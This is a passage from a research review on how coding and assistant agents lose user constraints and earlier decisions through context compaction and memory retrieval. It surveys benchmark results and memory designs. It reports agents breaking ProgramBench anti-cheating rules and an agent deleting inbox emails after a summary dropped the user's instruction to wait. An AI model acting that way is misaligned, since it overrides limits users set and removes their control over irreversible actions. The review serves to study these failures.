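More emphatic wording helped somewhat. In this set-up, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both phrases gave 37%. In a test on chats with a different prompt, repeating a constraint up to about ten times helped, but repeating it more than 30 times made little further difference.

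The injected constraints are artificial in that the rest of each history was written without them. The assistant in that history may therefore break the constraint repeatedly, and a summariser might reasonably treat the constraint as obsolete. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

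### Losing a constraint and ignoring it

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models followed the constraints, mostly with questions that offered one compliant and one non-compliant option. With the tool-use histories and one fixed summariser, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant option this often:

| What the model had in its context | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46% |
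| Summary of the history with the constraint | 59% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65% |
| Summary followed directly by the constraint | 98% |

Restoring the full history would have raised compliance by only about 7 points. Most of the shortfall occurred even without compaction, because the model made poor use of an instruction 100,000 tokens back. Two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, complied more often when given the summary (60% and 46%) than when given the full history (46% and 39%).

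Compaction reduced compliance much more when gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools than when it chose between two options. On six constraints whose violation is easy to recognise, it complied in 73% of judged cases with the full history and 32% with the summary. The two-option questions may therefore understate the harm to agents, although the free-form test covers fewer constraints and only one model.

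The model followed the constraint almost every time in both tests when it came right after a short summary.

### A separate list of constraints

On the chat histories, telling the summariser to preserve every constraint raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so both models still lost most of the constraints.

Wang and colleagues had more success using a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summariser to preserve constraints. The model reads each user message as it arrives and, if the message contains an instruction meant to last, adds a one-sentence version to a list. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the end of the summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model reads only short messages, so a long history doesn't dilute them. Later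 compactions also don't rewrite the list.

However, the test was fairly easy for the extractor. It is prompted to check whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and the injected constraints began with "For the rest of this session". Yue's instruction had no such opening and referred to one inbox. The extractor is also told to exclude instructions for the current task and discard uncertain cases, so it might have discarded hers.

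The retention figures also count only the constraints the extractor caught, so they don't measure how many one-off requests it stored by mistake. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but it has no step for deleting a constraint the user withdraws. If Yue had eventually approved the deletions, the instruction to wait would still have been on the list, which could have kept the agent from changing course when it should.

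The extractor takes constraints only from user messages, so it would save the user's instruction "don't switch databases without asking" but not the agent's own finding that library B corrupts records.

### Benchmarks that barely register the loss

An agent can lose its instructions without scoring lower on a benchmark. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran stronger models than most of those in CONPACT on tasks that take hours. The agents had to reproduce a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read (ProgramBench), and train a small language model (PostTrainBench). All of them used the OpenCode harness.

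Salle and colleagues varied the number of tokens that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run at the lowest and less than once at the highest. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed with the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a window of the same size, compacted about once per run at most, so its results are weak evidence of how compaction affects scores.

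GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at compaction thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000, where it compacted about 28 times per run. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. The number of compactions alone can't explain the PaperBench drop, because GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more. Newer models may write better summaries or have had more practice at continuing from them, but Salle and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

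Salle and colleagues used only three papers from PaperBench and two programs from ProgramBench, with two runs per task in each condition, so each PaperBench score at a given threshold is based on about six runs. The scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission. The uncertainty on PostTrainBench was too large to draw a conclusion for any model.

Salle and colleagues also compared compaction methods at the 160,000-token threshold, and none beat an ordinary summary by the working model. Removing the model's older reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't lower the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Perhaps GPT-5.4 relies more on conclusions that appear only in its reasoning, though they didn't test this. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score also fell to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from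 0.38 to 0.18. Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error.

Another method saved the complete context to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. No model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. The file keeps everything, but the agent has to know to look in it, and reading a large part of it would fill the context again.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

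ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. Salle and colleagues used a language model to check each summary for the rules, and a person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the model's labels.

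On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the summary after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries.

The loss slows as compactions accumulate, whereas Colaco and Lahjouji predicted accelerating errors. The first compaction removed 31% of the rules on average. If each later one had removed the same share of the remaining rules, about 97% would be gone after ten, but the actual figure is 64%. A rule that gets into the first summary therefore seems to have a better chance of lasting. However, the curve mixes models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Opus 4.6, so the later points come mostly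 from models that omitted more rules from the start, which explains part of the curve's rise.

For instructions from real users, Salle and colleagues turned to SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions. They sampled 44 sessions that contained a compaction and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that were still in force when it happened. The next summary preserved 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

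| Type of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build (feature requirements) | 6.2% |
| How to work (process instructions) | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone (scope exclusions) | 36.8% |

The summaries dropped process instructions and scope exclusions about six times as often as feature requirements. The counts are small, since the summaries dropped only 6 of 96 feature requirements and 14 of 39 process instructions. A second, stricter language model counted 24.5% of all constraints as dropped, but it found the same contrast between feature requirements and the other two types.

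### When a missing rule gets broken

Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules more often once the summary had dropped them. In ProgramBench, they took 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction and followed each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 intervals when the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 when the summary had kept it (0.3%). In SWE-chat, among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). Violations were more common after a drop in both datasets, but either difference could be due to chance.

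Agents sometimes break rules they haven't forgotten. In ten of the 12 ProgramBench runs in which Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction. The GPT models' first violation nearly always came after a compaction, and mostly after a summary had dropped the rule. But their summaries dropped most of the rules at almost every compaction, so this timing is weak evidence that forgetting caused the violations.

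When Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs a score of zero on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, scores fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compactions to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Without this penalty, scores stayed roughly flat. However, longer runs have both more compactions and more chances to break a rule, so scores could have fallen even if the summaries had kept every rule.

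Losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour only when the agent would otherwise do what the rule forbids. This may be why the inbox experiment produced a clearer effect. An agent that has listed hundreds of old newsletters and is told "Keep going" can easily move on to deleting them, but an agent rebuilding a file manager may have little reason to go online in most intervals, with or without the rule.

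### Progress on disk, instructions in the chat

Much of the gap between 17% retention in one study and 81% in the other disappears once we separate the results by model and kind of instruction.

| Instructions | Summariser | Share kept | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected constraints | Open-weight models | 9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Injected constraints | GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | Wang and colleagues |
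| Constraints from GitHub issues | Open-weight models | 21–29% | Wang and colleagues |
| ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% | Salle and colleagues |
| ProgramBench rules | GPT-5.4 | 41% | Salle and colleagues |
| ProgramBench rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | Salle and colleagues |
| Process instructions and scope exclusions from users | Models in Claude Code | 63–64% | Salle and colleagues |
| Feature requirements from users | Models in Claude Code | 94% | Salle and colleagues |

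The ProgramBench figures average over all the compactions in a run and the others cover a single compaction, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of model clearly matters a great deal. The injected constraints were also unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas a real user's constraints usually concern the work in progress. The largest group in SWE-chat, feature requirements, describes the product itself, and most of these would not count as side constraints in CONPACT because removing them would change the task.

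Salle and colleagues attribute the flat benchmark scores to what the agent can re-read. After a compaction, an agent can recover most of its progress even from a poor summary by opening its files and running its tests, but it can't recover an instruction that exists only in the conversation. Prohibitions are especially hard to recover because obeying them leaves no trace. A requested feature is visible in the code once the agent has built it, but nothing in the code shows that the agent has stayed off the internet for 300 steps.

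The summariser itself kept most feature requirements in SWE-chat. Recovery from disk can't explain the low loss, because the judge looked only at the text of the summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what is needed to continue the task. That includes what to build next, but the task can continue without a record of what the model must not do.

The two studies together suggest that, as a rule of thumb, a commitment is likely to survive compaction if the agent needs it for the next step or will see it again in its files. It is at risk of being dropped if the user stated it once, early on, and it limits how the agent works instead of describing what the agent should produce.

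Neither study tracked decisions that agents made themselves, but the same reasoning should apply to those decisions. Compaction is more likely to drop the evidence against library B than the choice of A, because the agent can finish the inventory service without knowing about the corrupted records. It could also drop an instruction from the programmer not to change libraries without asking, since the agent can finish without that too.

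## Choosing from notes and retrieved memories

An agent can also carry a decision into a new conversation through its external memory, which works as a cycle. The agent or its harness writes entries, updates them when something changes, and later reads some of them back into the prompt. Let M_t be the contents of the store, x_t the user's message and y_t the agent's reply and actions. Adapting the notation of Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, we can describe the cycle with a writing function W, which includes updates, and a reading function R:

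M_{t+1} = W(M_t, x_t, y_t)

E_t = R(M_t, x_t)

The agent bases its choice on its current conversation and the entries E_t, so the rest of the store has no effect on the choice. A reversal can start at any stage of the cycle.

| Stage | What goes wrong | In the library project |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent never records the decision | It starts coding with A and saves nothing about B |
| Writing | The agent stores a guess as a fact | "A may be failing" becomes "A is unreliable" |
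| Updating | An old entry stays in place | "Database: B" from the first day sits beside "Database: A" |
| Reading | Entries conflict, and the query decides which one appears | A search about speed finds only B's benchmark |
| Reading | The agent reads the right entry and ignores it | The load test is in the prompt, but the agent still uses B |

### One store, two questions

Suppose the store for the library project holds three entries:

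1. Library B: fast on checkout queries.
2. Load test: B corrupts records.
3. Inventory service database: library A.

Many stores rank entries by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Counting shared words is cruder but easier to follow. If we ignore small words such as "on" and "the", we can score an entry as

shared words / √(words in query × words in entry).

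Each entry has five words that count, and each of the two questions below has four.

| Entry | "Which library is the inventory service database?" | "Which library is fast for checkout queries?" |
|---|---|---|
| B is fast | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| B corrupts records | 0 | 0 |
| The project uses A | 0.89 | 0.22 |

If the harness returns only the best match, the agent picks A after the first question and B after the second, even though the memory store hasn't changed. An agent might ask the first question when it resumes work on Monday and the second when a customer complains about a slow checkout.

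If the search returns two entries, both questions bring back the same pair in opposite orders. The agent learns that the project uses A and that B is faster, but it never sees the load test, which shares no words with either question. Returning all three entries would solve the problem here, but a real store can hold thousands. Embeddings would probably connect "database" with "records", so the load test would no longer score zero, but they would still rank entries by how closely they resemble the question. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise existing memory systems for this, because an entry can resemble a request without mattering to the decision, or matter to the decision without resembling the request.

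### What a search leaves behind

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could learn how people want to be helped, such as whether to ask before acting or how much to explain. They simulated four users, each with 14 of these preferences at work and 14 in personal life. In 99 sessions spread across four simulated months, the users reacted to what the agent did but never stated their preferences directly. In the test sessions that followed, the agent could access earlier conversations only through its memory.

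One of the four memory systems was a plain file that the agent read in full. The other three searched a store and put up to ten results in the prompt. Averaged over four models, agents with the file chose the right setting 59.2% of the time, against 49.6% with no memory and 45.2% for random choice. The three search-based systems scored about 50%, so they gave almost no benefit.

To find out why, Li and colleagues had a language model read a sample of the test prompts. A preference that applied to the decision appeared in 60 of 111 prompts with the file but in only 7 of 334 with the search-based systems. The searches mostly found what earlier tasks had been about. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. Every memory store contained the objection, but the search over raw messages returned the reminder without it, and the agent again chose to contact the user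 often.

The harness in this experiment searched with the user's latest message. An agent that wrote its own queries might do better if it knew what to look for. Li and colleagues also checked the contents of the stores for only two decisions, so they don't know how often the writing stage had already lost the preference. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, found that the memory systems they tested tended to store facts about a topic without the context, time or source that showed how to interpret them.

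### Keeping up with a change

Each simulated user also changed five preferences after something went wrong, such as the agent sending a message too early. An agent scored on one of these only if it chose the old setting before the event and the new one afterwards. Agents with the file did this in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory and 10.8% to 15.0% for agents with search.

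The file helped, but comparing it with having no memory overstates how much. An agent without memory tends to repeat its default choice, which can't be right both before and after the preference changes. An agent that picked at random, with a 45% chance of being right each time, would get both right in about 20% of cases (0.45²). With the current preference written in the prompt, agents got both right 98.3% of the time, so the models could follow a change when they were told about it.

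The file did worse where a user wanted different things at work and at home. Across 18 such pairs of settings, agents with the file got both halves right 14.4% of the time, against 21.8% with no memory, and in 26.9% of pairs they applied one context's setting in the other. One user asked in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and agents based on three of the four models then applied it in every repeat of a work session where the user wanted something else. With so few pairs, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the file made agents worse, but the example shows how a note can lead an agent to apply a preference more consistently than the user wants.

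Agents also ignored preferences that were in the prompt. For the five settings that agents found hardest to carry out, stating the preference raised the share of correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that a judge model rated as following the preference rose only from 24% to 59%. One agent selected the setting that hides its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. A coding agent might similarly confirm that the project uses A and then import B, if B is the library it normally uses, though this extrapolates from how agents write replies to how they write code.

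### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents also store lessons, which are general advice drawn from earlier runs. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether an agent would turn a chance failure into a lesson and then abandon a good choice because of it.

He built 256 small scenarios, each with two tools for a recurring task and a log of their past results. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. A scripted agent used the better tool and hit a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from this run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model was then given the full log, the failed run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

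Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson. The rate was 0.4% both when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and when the lesson was written after a success. The log was in the prompt throughout, so the agent changed its choice because of what its memory had added to the record, not because any text was missing.

The failure is new evidence that could in principle justify a switch, but it lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, against 60.4% for the other tool. In half of the scenarios, the log included a note that failures were independent, which rules out a continuing fault, and the lesson raised the share of bad choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such note, and the lesson raised the share by about 18 points. An agent could reasonably suspect a continuing fault in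 those scenarios, but the lesson added no evidence of one.

Some lessons contained sensible advice that the later session misapplied. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. The next session read this and started a new run with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson to expect a failure in roughly one run in eight, and its later session kept the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after the failure lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

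Good luck had almost no effect. After a lucky success with the worse tool, agents chose it again 0.4% of the time when they had the lesson and 0.3% when they had an irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the difference, because after a failure the writer has to work out why the run failed, which assumes there was a mistake. Nakayashiki didn't test this directly, but asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing, reduced them to 3.1%.

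Neither change has been tested on a tool that was actually broken. An instruction that discourages agents from learning from bad luck might also discourage them from learning from a real fault. The study also had no condition in which the note recorded the failure as a plain fact, so some of the effect attributed to the advice may have come from mentioning the failure again. Nakayashiki preregistered the analysis, but language models did most of the work on the study and no outside person has reviewed it.

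### Errors that return after deletion

A bad entry may come back after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a faulty lesson guides an agent's actions, the harness stores a record of those actions, and a model later derives the same lesson from that record. Suppose our agent once saved "this project uses B" by mistake and worked with B for a day. If somebody deletes the note but leaves that day's transcripts, the next model to summarise them could easily conclude that the project uses B.

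Their evidence for this loop is suggestive at best. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents succeeded less often with it in the prompt than without it. In most of the six settings, lessons written from records produced with a flagged lesson in the prompt were more often flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson can be flagged just because agents retrieve it for harder tasks, and the results don't include the number of lessons in each group.

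Wang and colleagues have better evidence about whether to keep lessons at all. They ran three open models through ten rounds of household, shopping and science tasks. Agents solved an average of 53.5% of new tasks with stored records of past runs, 49.0% with stored lessons, and 49.3% with both. Their proposed remedy, "Anti-Persistence", keeps only the records and results. It either uses these directly or writes new guidance for the current task and then discards that guidance. Agents solved 59.9% of tasks this way.

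Discarding the guidance worked better than keeping it in all four settings tested, but the gain ranged from 3.3 to 28 points, with larger gains for the weaker model. Wrong advice also did little immediate damage in another test, on 30 AppWorld tasks. Agents succeeded 20% of the time with deliberately wrong stored skills and 23% with none, a difference of about one task. With useful skills, they succeeded 40% of the time.

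These results concern general lessons carried from one task to another, so they don't imply that an agent should discard its decisions. Anti-Persistence would keep the record of an event, such as "B corrupted records in this morning's load test", but discard an inference from it, such as "Fast libraries are unsafe". "We chose A" is also a record, and without it the agent would have to decide again.

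### Linking an entry to its evidence

An agent could keep its lessons and check them when in doubt. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a short diagnosis of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. WikiTrace prompts the agent to open these sources whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or disagrees with another lesson.

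One study measured how often memory made agents fail tasks that they had solved in at least two of three runs without memory.

| Condition | Share of those tasks failed |
|---|---|
| Running again without memory | 9.7% |
| Lessons without links | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links to their sources | 4.5% |

The first row shows how much of the failure comes from ordinary variation between runs. A language model examined 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and traced 52% of the failures to a memory entry the agent followed. The most common problem was that the entry was wrong.

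In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent followed the wrong lesson and failed when it had only the lessons. When it also had the links, it opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. The library agent faces the same kind of conflict between a speed benchmark and a load test.

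Saving an agent's full context to a file didn't help in the compaction experiments described earlier. Links may work better because each one leads to a particular run and the prompt specifies when to follow it. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because the agents without links also had no instruction to check. Lee and colleagues also put every lesson in the prompt, so their agents never had to search. If a search returned only "B is fast", the agent would see no disagreement and have little reason to follow a link. On average, each task cost 1.17 times as much with links as with the lessons alone.

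### Conflicts that belong to the user

Conflicting entries in a store can both be correct. A programmer might want library B for throwaway demos, where speed matters and losing records is acceptable, and library A for anything that customers use. An agent that switches between them on that basis is doing what the programmer wants. If the store recorded only "prefers A", the agent would be more consistent, but it would use the wrong library for demos.

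Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 541 cases in which memories conflict and the request omits the information needed to resolve the conflict. In 193 of them, the user's preference depends on a context that the request doesn't mention. Each memory applies only in certain contexts, and these don't overlap, so an agent that doesn't know the context can't know which memory applies, however well it remembers them all. In another 121 cases, the user's behaviour keeps changing. In the other 227, sources disagree, as when a written policy and a verbal exception give different rules for an insurance claim.

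Even with all the relevant memories in the prompt, models were better at noticing a conflict than at adjusting their actions or asking the question that would resolve it. Yang and colleagues conclude that no fixed rule for choosing between conflicting memories is enough. "Always use the newest entry" would fail the programmer above, since the newest entry might come from a demo. The agent would do better to ask whether customers will use the new service, or to start with something easy to undo.

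Only the inconsistencies in the first group are clearly ones an agent should leave alone. A user who keeps changing their mind may want help deciding, and when two sources disagree, both may be out of date.

### What a decision log should contain

Lu and colleagues point out that both common ways of updating a store lose something. Overwriting "database: B" with "database: A" removes the fact that the project tried B and rejected it. Leaving both entries in place gives the agent no way to tell which is current. In their system, each record has a claim, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and a status of active, superseded or retracted. A log entry for the library decision could use the same idea:

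- **Choice:** library A for the inventory service database, in production.
- **Reason:** B corrupts records under load (see logs/run3.txt).
- **Rejected:** B, although it is fast on checkout queries.
- **Reopen if:** a new release of B passes the same load test, or A fails it.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. Agents nearly always selected the right setting when Li and colleagues put it in the prompt, which supports recording the choice and showing it when the agent decides. The spread of preferences from home to work supports recording the scope. The results from Lee and colleagues support linking the reason to its source. Lu and colleagues report that their memory system did best among those they compared on two personal-assistant benchmarks, but they credit the gain in answering questions to training the system to select records for the current request, so the format alone may not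 explain it. Their records also describe users' preferences, not an agent's own decisions.

None of these experiments tests a list of rejected options or a condition for reopening, so the benefit of both is inferred. Naming the rejected option and its appeal should help because an agent about to switch is likely to search for the words that make that option attractive. Suppose the small store has a single entry that reads "Inventory service database: library A. Rejected: B, fast on checkout queries but corrupts records." It has 12 words that count and shares four with each question, so it scores 0.58 for both. If the old note about B's speed is still in the store, that note scores higher on the second question, but a search that returns two entries now also returns the reason B was rejected. If the new entry replaces the three old ones, every search finds the whole decision.

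Recording when to reopen a decision should help an agent tell whether a revision is warranted, but the agent may apply the condition too loosely. In Nakayashiki's examples, agents took advice about recovering from an error within a run and used it to choose a tool for the next run. An agent that reads "Reconsider if A has problems" could therefore migrate after one timeout. "Reopen if A fails the load test" is harder to misread, and the agent can check it before changing any code.

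## How a visible record of past choices holds an agent to them

A decision log helps only if an agent that sees its earlier choice is more likely to keep it. Language models tend to keep a choice they can see, often more firmly than the evidence justifies, so a log can also make an agent keep a mistaken choice.

### Showing and hiding a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The models then gave a final answer to a second prompt, which repeated the question and either showed their first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The researchers invented the adviser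 so they could vary its advice and accuracy freely.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 versions of the second prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a larger Gemma model and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They dropped a fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, from further analysis because it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

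| Model | Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Blank | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Opposing | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | Opposing | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | Opposing | 81.8% | 36.2% |

(The 12% follows from Gemma's average of 32.5% across the three kinds of advice, because it almost never changed its answer when the advice agreed.)

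The rows with blank advice almost directly test the effect of deleting a decision record. The model learns nothing new about the city between its two answers, so any change is an unwarranted reversal. Hiding the record raised GPT-4o's reversal rate from under 1% to about 35%.

This experiment differs from an agent's situation in several ways. In the hidden version, the model was told that "xx" had replaced its answer and that it could change the original, which may have encouraged it to think again. Answers were also sampled at a temperature of 1, so some of the changes were random. The model still had everything it had used the first time, whereas compaction often removes evidence along with the decision. No work depended on the model's first answer, while an agent that has written forty steps of code around library A can see that code.

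### Whose choice the record shows

The models' responses still depended on the question, not only on the visible answer. In a control experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. However, this error is much easier to spot than a wrong choice of database library.

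Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible, even with the evidence in the prompt. When the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, Gemma changed 33.2% of its answers with the first answer hidden and 17.2% with it shown.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when that answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have led Gemma to give that model's answer less weight. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related bias in six open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

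This could matter for compaction in agents such as Hermes, which presents its summary as background reference. An agent may be less likely to keep to a decision in such a summary than to the same decision in its own earlier message, even if the summary copies it perfectly. This extrapolates from single questions to long tasks, but researchers could test it by moving one sentence between the summary and the agent's message.

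### Too little doubt, then too much

Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal chooser that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was right. If the model has confidence c in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy q chooses the other option, its confidence should become

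c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q].

With c = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The ideal chooser loses some confidence but keeps its answer. It switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma 3 12B switched much more readily. When its answer was hidden and the opposing adviser was 70% accurate, it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 0.96. With a 60% accurate adviser, the threshold was 0.92. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, and so provided no information, the threshold was 0.77.

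On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule gives would take confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, enough to reverse the choice. The ratio for opposing advice was 3.40 for the larger Gemma model and 2.44 for GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't calculate it for o1-preview because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities.

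Showing a model its earlier answer raised its confidence. With blank advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when it was shown. Opposing advice made Gemma underconfident, which partly cancelled the overconfidence from seeing its answer. Its confidence was 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it shown. For GPT-4o, showing the answer helped much less, and confidence stayed 0.25 too low.

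An agent that loses its record of a decision may therefore be more likely to reverse it, either at random or in response to a weak objection. An agent that can see it chose A might ignore a comment in some documentation that "most teams prefer B", but the same comment could be enough to make it start migrating to B once the record is gone.

Adding an agent's stated confidence to the record may not help much. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states in words reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. An entry such as "90% sure about A" could therefore make a guess look like a tested result.

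### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent that sees its past choices also sees its past mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies the effect of visible mistakes with a task that requires no planning. The prompt gives each of a set of common words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

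The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't produce a new one through arithmetic alone.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone also reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 largely avoided the loss from length, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Errors may lead to more errors because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a transcript full of errors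 is likely to continue with another.

Thinking before answering removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, meaning that earlier errors in the prompt no longer made new ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. The experiment also removed their earlier thinking from the prompt, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't prevent self-conditioning.

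Reasoning models can still be influenced by their past choices. In the latitude experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown, averaged over all kinds of advice. The experiments used different models and tasks, so reasoning may protect against repeated arithmetic errors without removing a preference for an earlier choice.

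Showing the model only its most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent building an inventory service can't recover the results of a load test from its last few edits.

Sinha and colleagues also estimated, from published records of failed agent runs, that similar behaviour appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general-assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. They made these estimates by reading notes about each failure. Nobody reran the agents with the earlier mistakes corrected, so some of the runs might have failed anyway.

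### Repetition in long runs

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a related problem in an agent playing Pokémon. The model could take in over a million tokens, but when its context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this anecdotal, and difficult parts of the game could also explain it, since an agent stuck in one would build up a long history and repeat its actions.

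The harness already had two features that might have limited repetition. According to the report's description, reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), it summarised and cleared the action history every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini reviewed the same context and criticised the agent's play. But the summaries stayed in the context, so a mistaken goal in one could outlast the actions that led to it.

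More recent evidence that models rely too much on their earlier output comes from ordinary chat. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, the new responses were often as good as those based on the full conversation, and sometimes better. In one case, a user asked for code that used one data-analysis method and later asked for a different one. The model wrote a correct program when it couldn't see the old code, but when it could, it carried over a setting that didn't belong and introduced a bug.

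These results don't show that an agent can do without its history. About 36% of the user messages made sense by themselves, and steps in a software project are less likely to. Deleting the whole conversation also made responses much worse. The summaries kept an outline of what the assistant had said and dropped the details, much as a decision log would. The comparison also depends on GPT-5's ratings of the responses.

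### Removing a mistake from the record

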